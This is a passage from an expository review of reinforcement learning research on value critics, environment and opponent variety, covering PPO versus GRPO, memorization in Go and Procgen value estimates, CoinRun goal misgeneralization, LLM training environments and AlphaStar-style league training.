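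The critic helped more in longer tasks. In Pendulum with 5-step runs, GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapping version of PPO at 4 runs per update. With 25-step runs it needed 256 runs per update, and with 200-step runs it needed 65,536. In the longest HalfCheetah runs, versions of PPO that bootstrapped lightly were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 runs per update. Removing bootstrapping entirely from the lightly bootstrapping version made almost no difference in the control tasks, so most of the critic's benefit there seems to come from subtracting its estimate to reduce noise, and little from using the estimate to replace later rewards.

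The language models followed the same pattern over a smaller range. On mathematical problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO had caught up at 1,024. On longer tasks in which a model types commands into a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results are less certain because they come from only one training run for each setting.

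The critic takes computing time, so which method is more efficient depends on the number of runs per update. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 runs per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048 runs, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. In mathematics, heavy bootstrapping was among the most efficient choices for small batches, where noise matters more than bias. All the critics in the study had access to information hidden from the language model, such as reference solutions, so a critic without that access might do less well.

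### More accurate estimates without better behavior

A critic can become more accurate without helping the agent. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, some with more than 300 commands. They chose PPO partly because GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task. On hard tasks the whole group often failed, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from, and each group had to wait for its slowest attempt. In a trial run, GRPO solved 51.7% of the test tasks after 10 training steps and the same share after 20. The final PPO model solved 64.0%, but it trained for longer, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the critic.

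In earlier experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues had trained the critic faster. Its explained variance became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the model's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the reward was part of the problem and replaced the pass-or-fail reward with the number of checks each attempt passed. When nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero, a critic that predicts zero is accurate, but its estimates can't distinguish an attempt that almost worked from one that achieved nothing.

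## Experiments that vary the training games and environments

An audit usually takes its test states from the agent's training conditions, so it can't show whether the value estimates depend on an accidental feature of those conditions. Several groups have studied this by changing the number or kind of games, levels and tasks in training and then testing agents on new ones. More variety has usually helped, whether the critic learns from final outcomes or bootstraps. But variety removes an accidental correlation only if the correlation fails in some of the training situations, and some kinds of extra variety have made almost no difference.

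### One result for a whole game of Go

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human professional at full-sized Go, judged positions partly with a value network. The network learned without bootstrapping, using the final result of each game as the target for every position in it. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained it on complete games between human players. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on games it had not seen. They concluded that the network had memorized the results of the training games instead of learning to judge new positions.

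AlphaGo's developers then had its move-choosing network, which had been trained by playing earlier versions of itself, play new games against itself. They took one position from each of 30 million games. After training on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the gap between the two errors fell from 0.18 to 0.008.

Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so they largely repeat the same evidence. Suppose that a corner pattern has no effect on who wins, and that it stays on the board for 150 moves in each of ten training games. If the player with the pattern wins seven of those games, the network sees 1,500 positions with the pattern, and that player goes on to win in 70% of them. If these were 1,500 independent results, the standard deviation of the win rate would be 1.3 percentage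 points, and 70% would be overwhelming evidence that the pattern is good. But there are only ten independent results, so the standard deviation is 16 points, and seven or more wins would occur by chance 17% of the time. A large network can also learn to recognize each game from its details and reproduce the result for all 150 positions without evaluating any of them.

The two experiments probably used about the same number of positions, because the human games that Silver and colleagues used to train the move-choosing network also contained 30 million positions. At their estimate of about 150 moves per game, that many positions come from only about 200,000 games, each with one result, whereas taking one position per game provides 30 million separate results.

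The source of the games also changed, so the errors of 0.37 and 0.234 aren't directly comparable. Human players differ in strength and style, while a single program played both sides in all the new games, which may have made their results easier to predict. A cleaner experiment would use only self-play games and compare training on many positions from each game with training on one. Silver and colleagues do provide some evidence that the second network learned more than one program's habits. On positions from human expert games, it predicted the winner more accurately than the average result of 100 quick simulated games from the same position.

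### From 100 levels to 100,000

Video games with computer-generated levels let researchers change how varied an agent's experience is while keeping the amount fixed. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents with PPO and bootstrapped the critic's targets with λ = 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away has a direct weight of only about 8% in the target.

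Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and trained every agent for 200 million steps. An agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while an agent with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000. In almost all of the games, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, although the agent had less time to practice each level. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, because an agent can first find rewards on easy levels and what it learns there helps on harder ones. In each of eight games, they also trained agents on only one hard level, where an agent acting at random almost never finds a reward. These agents still had an average return of zero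 after 200 million steps.

Another experiment shows that scores on familiar levels can be misleading. Each run began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level in a fixed sequence whenever it finished one. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. But when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. Many Atari experiments resemble the fixed sequence, because the agent starts every run from nearly the same point.

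Variety also made training harder. A small network often used for Atari games learned almost nothing, while larger networks did better on both familiar and new levels. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, struggled to learn with its default settings. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the diverse levels made its updates too noisy. Averaging the updates from eight parallel workers helped greatly, although Rainbow remained less consistent than PPO.

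These results are all game scores, which depend on the critic only indirectly. A critic could estimate values poorly on new levels while the policy still chose good actions, or the policy could fail for reasons unrelated to the critic.

### Backgrounds that reveal a level's length

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the value estimates themselves. Their main example is two levels of the Procgen game Ninja, in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal on the right. The levels begin with equivalent scenes but have different backgrounds, one black and one blue. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With γ = 0.999, the values at the start are therefore about

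10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

The agent sees only part of the level, so the opening scene doesn't show how far away the goal is. A critic can still predict both values exactly by memorizing which background goes with which level. The correlation is accidental because the background doesn't affect the distance to the goal.

Suppose that new levels take 24 or 50 steps equally often, whatever their background. A critic that memorized the backgrounds is right on half of them and wrong by 0.25 on the rest. A critic that ignores the background and always predicts the average, 9.64, is wrong by 0.125 every time. Their average squared errors are:

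| Critic | Two training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 0 | 0.031 |
| Always predicts 9.64 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The critic that fits the training levels worse has half the error on new levels. Critics trained on more levels tend to learn this better solution. With two levels, the background is enough to tell them apart, but with thousands, levels with similar backgrounds have many different lengths. Predicting from the background then produces errors during training, and the updates reduce the background's influence.

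Raileanu and Fergus tested this idea with agents that trained on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. Each agent trained for 25 million steps, which is 125,000 steps per level with 200 levels and 2,500 with 10,000. The critics bootstrapped with λ = 0.95. In most games, agents with more training levels scored higher on new levels, but their critics had a larger error at the end of training.

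A larger training error doesn't by itself prove that the estimates are better. The error measures the distance to targets partly based on the critic's own estimates, and an agent that plays better may also get more variable returns. Other measurements support the explanation more directly. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, Raileanu and Fergus compared the estimates for the opening scenes of 200 levels that all the agents had trained on. The estimates generally became more alike as the number of training levels grew, as expected if a level's length is hard to predict from its opening scene. These games are a favorable selection, because Raileanu and Fergus chose the three where the effect was easiest to see.

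They also tracked the estimates through whole levels. On a level that takes 50 steps, the true value rises almost in a straight line toward 10 as the agent approaches the goal. The estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose in the same way, which suggests it had memorized how many steps remained. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern, although that agent played better on new levels.

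In a third check, they took 1,000 scenes from training levels and replaced the background of each with ten others. An ideal critic would give the same estimate for every version of a scene. In some cases, the estimates of the agent trained on 10,000 levels changed less than the outputs of methods that Raileanu and Fergus had designed to ignore such details. Those methods trained on only 200 levels, so the comparison shows the benefit of variety, not a weakness of the methods.

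### What more levels can't tell the critic

Even with unlimited levels, a critic that sees only the opening scene can't predict how long a particular level will be. For a given scene, its average squared error has two parts:

variance of the return + (average return − estimate)²

The variance and the average are both taken over all levels that begin with an equivalent scene. Training on more levels can bring the estimate closer to the average return, which shrinks the second part of the error. In the Ninja example, the average is 9.64, and an estimate equal to it still has an error of 0.016, which is the variance between short and long levels. Only more information, such as a view of the whole level, can reduce that variance. The Sudoku critic had such information because it saw the solved grid.

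An estimate of 9.64 is therefore correct as an average over levels but too low for every short level and too high for every long one. This error often doesn't matter for choosing actions, because the agent should run to the right in both. If it waits for one step instead, the value drops by 0.0098 on the short level and 0.0095 on the long one, so the advantage of waiting is nearly the same, although the values differ by 0.25.

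Raileanu and Fergus improved the policy without adding training levels. PPO commonly uses one network for both the policy and the critic, so features that the critic needs to memorize levels can also influence the agent's actions. They gave the critic its own network and had the policy network predict advantages instead of values. With 200 training levels per game, the average score on new levels was 62% higher than PPO's. When they kept the networks separate but had the policy network predict values, scores on new levels were lower.

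The new critic learned from the whole observed return, without bootstrapping, and its estimates still rose in a nearly straight line through a level. Memorization thus occurred both with and without bootstrapping, as the Go results would suggest. Scores improved because the policy didn't share the critic's features, so the improvement isn't evidence that the critic's estimates had become more reliable on new levels.

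### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels to train the CoinRun critic that valued the end of the level instead of the coin. That is ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap between performance on familiar and new levels. The critic bootstrapped with λ = 0.95. Since the coin was always at the end, every additional level repeated the same association.

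The toy model of CoinRun, which ended with weights of 8 for the wall and 2 for the coin, suggests why placing the coin randomly in only 2% of levels can make a large difference. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the agent visits both the coin and the wall in each level where they are apart. The first such level lowers the wall's weight to 7.2 and raises the coin's to 2.8. The weights still add up to 10, so the standard levels produce no error and don't undo the correction.

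Each further level of this kind reduces the wall's weight by another tenth, so after 42 of them it is below 0.1. If only 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, this takes about 2,100 levels in total. A real network is more complicated, and an agent that runs past the coin never learns what it is worth. But the example shows that a small share of exceptions can be enough to correct the wall's weight if the other levels don't undo the correction.

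In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, agents were less likely to miss the coin and run to the end when the coin was placed randomly in a larger share of the training levels. The experiment measured behavior, so it is only indirect evidence that the critic's estimates also improved.

The policy and the critic can learn different shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues let a CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training. An agent following those estimates would have stayed there or turned back, but this one kept running right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. On the training levels, running right had always led to the wall, so training had not revealed the difference between running right and running to the wall.

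Spreading the reward over a small area is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on the reward's location. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first put cheese in the upper right corner of every maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, by contrast, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each CoinRun level was enough.

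One possible reason for the difference is that a mouse that goes to the corner still ends up close to cheese a few squares away, so it loses little reward by taking the shortcut. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin may run or jump past it and get no reward. Neither experiment tests this explanation, but together they indicate that the amount of variety an agent needs depends on how often the shortcut fails and how much reward the agent loses when it does.

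### When training leaves the goal open

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. The training reward was equally consistent with "reach yellow things" and "reach diagonal lines", and a million more mazes with yellow lines would not change that. To distinguish the two goals, the designer has to include red lines or yellow gems in training and decide which of them earn a reward.

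A value can also change when the number of objects changes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Every key was useful, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now worthless. An estimate of a key's value could have been accurate in every training maze and still be wrong in the new ones.

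### Changing how the environment responds

Researchers often vary the physics in simulated robots' environments, so that the same action has somewhat different effects in each one. In *domain randomization*, they pick one of these environments at random for each run. The agent needs many environments to practice in, but sometimes a designer can get only a final score from some of them. For example, a client may agree to score an agent's performance on a private computer network without revealing what happened there.

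Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this situation in simulated control tasks. Ordinary PPO agents did well in a small set of training environments but much worse in new ones. Their method trains several agents in those same training environments, each with a different reward function, then scores them with the original reward in a larger set of additional environments. It keeps the best agent, adjusts the reward functions based on the scores, and repeats.

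Agents trained this way did about as well in new environments as agents that used domain randomization on both sets. The additional environments therefore helped even though no critic learned from experience in them. But this doesn't show that value estimates became more accurate, because each critic predicts the adjusted reward, which can differ from the original.

### More kinds of task for language models

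Designers of language-model agents now train them in hundreds or thousands of environments, which are programs that set tasks and check the results. Much of this work replaces the critic with a group average, the average reward of several new answers to the same problem. Because each average uses only answers to one problem, it can't transfer an accidental correlation from one problem to another, though the policy can still learn such correlations. The scores below therefore measure how well the models act in new environments, and are at most indirect evidence of how well a learned critic would perform.

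In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for tasks such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each can generate an unlimited number of problems, so a model that trains in only a few environments doesn't run out of new ones. This helps separate the effect of task variety from the effect of the amount of data. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained models on collections of up to 256 others. Performance on the unseen environments consistently improved as the training collection grew.

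Problem difficulty also mattered. In the sorting environment, for example, the model begins with short lists. Once it solves at least 90% of the problems at the hardest current level, the program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones. Zeng and colleagues compared this adjustable range with fixed ranges of difficulty in the same environment. The adjustable range gave better results both there and in the 50 unseen environments.

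This is partly because the training uses group averages, which need both right and wrong answers to each problem. A fixed set of easy problems soon stops producing both, and a fixed set of hard ones may not produce both at first. So at least part of the benefit comes from having more usable problems, which is different from breaking an accidental correlation.

In their largest experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. But the original training was already bringing little improvement, and the new training changed the type of problem and the way difficulty was set as well as the number of environments,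 so the difference of 2.88 points can't be attributed to variety alone.

### Tools that sometimes fail

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a much larger effort. The team trained a 560-billion-parameter model in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 fields, again using group averages instead of a critic. In many of these environments, the model has to use a set of software tools and a database to carry out a user's request.

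A program that generates this many environments may add tools without correctly filling in the data they depend on, so a sound solution can fail and receive no reward. Averaging over more attempts doesn't remove this error, because it always lowers the estimate for a good solution. The team therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on is already in place.

In ordinary training environments, users give clear instructions and tools work reliably. The team also trained one version of the model in less reliable conditions, gradually adding ambiguous requests, tool failures and incomplete results while keeping the tasks solvable. The table compares the scores on two tests of tool use, with and without such noise.

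| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Training without noise | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Adding noise to training changed scores on the ordinary tests by about one point or less, but raised scores on the noisy tests by 7.2 and 4.9 points. Training without noise had improved the ordinary τ²-Bench score by 8.3 points but the noisy one by only 3.4. Much of what the model had learned therefore depended on tools and users behaving well. As with the coin in CoinRun, the most useful change was to vary in training the condition that would differ in testing.

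### When more environments added little

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, report a case in which the number of environments hardly mattered. They varied the supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. The solutions covered puzzles from either 16 or 399 of Zeng and colleagues' environments, and came from one, six or twelve other language models, called teachers. The total number of solutions stayed the same, so with 399 environments, each supplied about one twenty-fifth as many solutions as with 16. All the models were then trained with the same reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles.

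The measure was the percentage of new puzzles a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. For a model with 4 billion parameters, going from 16 to 399 environments while keeping the number of teachers fixed raised this percentage by as much as 6.4 points, but by less than half a point with twelve teachers. Going from one teacher to twelve raised it by about 18 points with either set of environments. The twelve teachers may already have provided enough different ways of solving problems that new types of puzzle added little.

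This measure gives little information about a problem's value, which is the model's average success rate on it. A model that solves a puzzle in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. So two models can have almost the same score even if one is far more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a set of solutions with varied reasoning steps against an equally large set of similar solutions, using a model with 7 billion parameters. After the same reinforcement learning, the model first trained on the varied set solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems from environments left out of the supervised stage, with eight attempts at each problem. The reinforcement learning included those environments, so they were not new to the model when it was tested. The result also comes from only one training run for each set.

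A likely reason is that varied solutions leave the model with more problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If the chance of success is p, the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose one model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Both succeed 50% of the time on average. If each group consists of eight attempts at the same problem, the first model never gets a group with both successes and failures, so it learns nothing. The second model gets such a group more than 99% of the time.

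Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 math problems, with eight attempts at each. The version trained on varied solutions was slightly less accurate on average, but it had both right and wrong attempts on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other version. This difference is in the direction the explanation predicts, but it is only five problems.

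## Experiments that vary the opponents

As the noughts-and-crosses example showed, the true value of a move depends on the opponent, so an estimate that is exactly right against one opponent can be badly wrong against another. Researchers have therefore trained agents against past versions of themselves, against populations of rivals and against deliberately different players. This usually makes an agent harder to beat, but it takes extra games and can weaken the agent against its closest rivals. Nearly all the evidence is win rates, which reveal little about how accurate the value estimates are.

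### One move with several true values

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Against an opponent who plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, rock wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, so its true value is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, its value is 0. Against an opponent who plays 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors, its value is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

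An agent that trains only against the scissors-heavy opponent learns that rock is worth +0.4, and more games only make the estimate more precise. If the agent then plays the paper-heavy opponent, the estimate is 0.8 too high. As with the coin in CoinRun, the error appears only when the conditions change.

The convergence theorems still apply if the opponents stay fixed. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes the standard argument. Averaging over the opponents' possible actions turns the game into a single-agent environment with its own transition probabilities, average rewards and exact values. This also works if the agent meets a random mixture of opponents, but the state must then include the history of the game, because earlier moves can reveal which opponent is playing.

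Each mixture of opponents has its own true values. If the agent plays the scissors-heavy and paper-heavy opponents equally often and can't tell them apart, rock is worth 0 on average. An estimate of 0 is right for the mixture but wrong by 0.4 against either opponent. Training against varied opponents stops the agent from relying on one opponent's habits, but it doesn't produce an estimate that is right against every opponent.

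### Learners that go round in circles

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors agent learns the best reply to the version before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. The fourth version is identical to the first, even though each new version beats its predecessor in every game. The value of rock against the latest version goes from 0 to −1 to +1 and back to 0, so the estimates of a critic that keeps up with these changes never settle.

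*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, damps the cycle by having each new version reply to an even mixture of all past versions. Suppose the first version again plays rock, and the agent breaks ties by picking the throw that the previous version didn't use. The next versions play paper twice, then scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. The table shows what each throw is worth against the mixture.

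| Past versions | Rock / paper / scissors | Value of rock | Value of paper | Value of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | 4 / 2 / 3 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| 99 | 34 / 32 / 33 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The new versions still cycle, but each one changes the mixture less than the last, so the values approach 0. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The newest version is still easy to beat on its own because it always plays the same throw. To be as hard to exploit as the mixture, the agent has to choose at random among all its versions when it plays.

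### Backgammon, where dice supply variety

TD-Gammon, the first major success of self-play, used no opponent pool. Gerald Tesauro developed it at IBM in the early 1990s, and it learned backgammon by playing both sides of every game with a single neural network. The network estimated the chances of each outcome from a position, TD(λ) corrected these estimates, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. Starting from random weights and a plain description of the board, it rivaled the best earlier programs within a few hundred thousand games. Later versions, which also used expert-designed features and looked further ahead, played close to the level of the best humans.

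In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro argued that the dice were one reason self-play worked. If a program without randomness plays itself at a game without chance, it repeats the same game until it learns something. Two backgammon games have the same first three rolls less than once in 5,000 times, so even a single policy reaches a wide range of positions. The dice also make the chance of winning vary fairly smoothly between similar positions, which makes it easier for a network to learn.

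In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair tested how much of TD-Gammon's success depended on TD learning. They repeatedly played a network against a slightly altered copy of itself and, when the copy won, moved the network's weights a little toward the copy's. This method uses no TD errors, yet it produced a competent player. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success more to self-play and the nature of backgammon than to TD learning. Tesauro replied that their network was substantially weaker than the 1992 TD networks and seemed to have learned only a linear approximation to good play.

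The exchange suggests that self-play in a game with dice is enough for competent play, and that TD learning adds a good deal of strength. It doesn't isolate the effect of the dice, because neither side compared backgammon with a version without chance. Dice also vary only the positions, so they don't expose a program to the responses of a player with a different style.

### AlphaGo's pool of past versions

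Go has no dice to vary the games, but Silver and colleagues varied the opponents when they trained AlphaGo's move-choosing network by reinforcement learning. They matched the current version against one chosen at random from a pool of earlier versions, and regularly added new versions to the pool. They wrote that this stabilizes training by preventing the network from overfitting to the current policy.

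The AlphaGo paper doesn't compare training against the pool of opponents with training against the current version alone, so AlphaGo's strength isn't evidence that the pool was necessary. The pool also affected the value network only indirectly, because the network's training games were all between two copies of the finished policy. Its targets therefore reflected results between equal players with the same style.

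### Partners who have only met each other

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on the particular players they trained with. They ran the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the pair's average combined reward over 100 episodes. If D is the average for pairs that trained together and O the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

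(D − O)/D

They call this dependence *joint policy correlation*. Their main test was a laser-tag game on a grid, in which a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The player hit returns to a starting point but loses no points. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 and pairs from different runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, and both agents could see almost the whole map.

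The loss grew to roughly 60% on a middle-sized map and 71.7% on the largest, where each player saw less of the map. There was almost no loss in two other games, collecting apples and finding a path. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that those tasks don't require the players to coordinate.

A true value is an average return, so these results show how much the true values changed. A critic that exactly predicted the combined reward of a familiar pair on the smallest map would have overestimated the reward of the average pair from different runs by 52%. The experiment didn't measure any critic's estimates, but it shows that a small change of partner can greatly change the true value.

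### Training against a growing population

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), generalizes fictitious play. It begins with one random policy for each player and then repeats a cycle:

1. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from a mixture of the existing policies.
2. The new policies join the pool.
3. Simulated games estimate how each combination of policies scores.
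4. A solver uses these scores to choose the next mixture.

The method becomes the circular chase from rock-paper-scissors if the mixture puts all its weight on the latest policy, and fictitious play if it weights all past policies equally. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy a minimum probability, so that no opponent ever dropped out of training.

For laser tag, they used a faster approximation that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, with random play at the lowest level. With ten levels, the loss fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. The first few levels produced most of the improvement on the largest map, where three levels reduced the loss to 24.6% and five reduced it to 15.6%.

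Part of the gain came from mixing policies during play. The 5.5% figure is for agents that drew a policy from their final mixture. When they used only the top-level policy, the loss on the smallest map was 14.7%. This is still less than half the original loss, so training against a population also improved the individual policy.

The method lowered scores in games that didn't have the problem it was meant to solve. With the method, pairs that had trained together scored 5% less in the apple game and 17% less in the path-finding game than pairs trained by ordinary independent learning. On the smallest laser-tag map they scored 7% less, but this was a small loss compared with the increase from 20.03 to 26.63 with unfamiliar partners.

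The choice of mixture also depends on the aim. In a small version of poker, a neural-network form of fictitious play eventually became harder to exploit than the population methods, but the population methods won more against weak fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the population methods had learned to recognize and exploit bad play, while fictitious play had moved closer to a safe equilibrium.

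Training a population takes a lot of computation because each new policy requires another round of reinforcement learning. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce this computation by collecting one set of games and using it to train new policies for all players. Those games may contain few examples of the moves a new policy would prefer, so the researchers add exploration to the data collection or alternate the shared training with the usual separate training for each player.

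### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of opponent variety is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time. Its strategies can beat each other in circles, and each player sees only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three types of agent:

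- *Main agents*, which are the ones meant for use, play their current selves and past players from the whole league.
- *Main exploiters* play only the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- *League exploiters* play past players from the whole league and look for weaknesses that these players share.

Frozen copies of all the agents periodically join the league. Exploiters often restart from a network that imitates human players, so they don't need to become good all-round players. If an exploiter finds a trick that beats a main agent, its frozen copy stays in the league and the main agent has to learn a defense.

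The league chooses past opponents by difficulty. If the agent beats an opponent in a fraction x of their games, that opponent's default weight is (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p favors hard opponents more strongly. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats nine opponents 90% of the time but a tenth only 10% of the time. Each of the nine has a weight of 0.01 and the tenth has a weight of 0.81, so the agent plays the tenth in 90% of these games. With equal weights, it would play the tenth in only 10% of them and could largely ignore its weakness against that opponent.

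Prioritizing opponents also changes the values the critic has to learn. In the example, the same policy would win 82% of its games if opponents were weighted equally, but only 18% with the prioritized weights. An estimate of the agent's chances that is accurate in training would therefore be far too low for an opponent chosen with equal probability.

Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

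| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only against its current self became strong but lost more than half of its games against some earlier version. Training only against past versions prevented much of this forgetting, but the agent was far weaker after the same amount of training. Training against both the current self and past versions kept both benefits. The resulting agent's Elo rating was only 21 points higher than that of the agent trained by pure self-play, so most of the difference would not have been visible from ratings alone.

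Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A 284-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 84%. The leagues also became harder to exploit. But removing all human data reduced the rating from 1,540 to 149, so human games supplied even more useful variety than the league did.

AlphaStar's critic learned by TD(λ) from a final reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. It also received the opponent's information, but only during training. When Vinyals and colleagues removed this information in a test against fixed opponents, the agent's average win rate fell from 82% to 22%. Without it, the critic has to average over every army the opponent might have. This is stronger evidence about the critic's role than the league comparisons, because the opponents stayed the same and only the critic's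 information changed.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in anonymous online games. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games didn't directly test whether someone could exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

### Rebuilding the league

Later attempts to reproduce the league had trouble generating enough variety. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) copied its structure for one of StarCraft II's three types of army, with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league's strategies remained very limited during the first five days. One possible reason is that the system generated games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 (another version of *TStarBot-X*, 2020).

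Han and colleagues then trained six starting networks on human games that featured different units or strategies, and added new types of exploiters. The league became more varied, and its main agent won nine of ten games against two master-level players. The experiment shows that a league's structure doesn't guarantee variety, but its computing budget was too small to fully test AlphaStar's method.

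In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the exploiters in their reimplementation of AlphaStar gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They therefore gave some exploiters specific strategies to follow. One group refined strategies that already worked well for the main agent, while another practiced strategies that the main agent rarely carried out properly. The researchers also trained the agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewarded them for scouting.

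After ten days of training with the same computing resources, each main agent played every saved player from both leagues. The reimplemented AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. The new agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. In a separate test after five days, each change raised the win rate against the hardest opponent, from 6% for the AlphaStar design to 21% with the directed exploiters, 19% with opponent prediction and 50% with both.

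After 50 days of training, the agent then played 20 games against each of three professional players. It led all of them at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned how it played, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins. The original AlphaStar had trained in a league of almost 900 players, but Huang and colleagues also report that human experts had easily beaten it with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive towers.

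### A steady win rate that hid a collapse

The same kind of failure can occur in a much simpler game. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two PPO agents against each other on a 10-by-10 grid, where each agent paints squares and can lock them permanently. One agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random after 8,000 episodes of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because both agents changed together.

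If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the starting position was worth about 0 against the partner and about −0.57 against random play. A designer who watched only the games between the two agents would have seen no sign of the problem.

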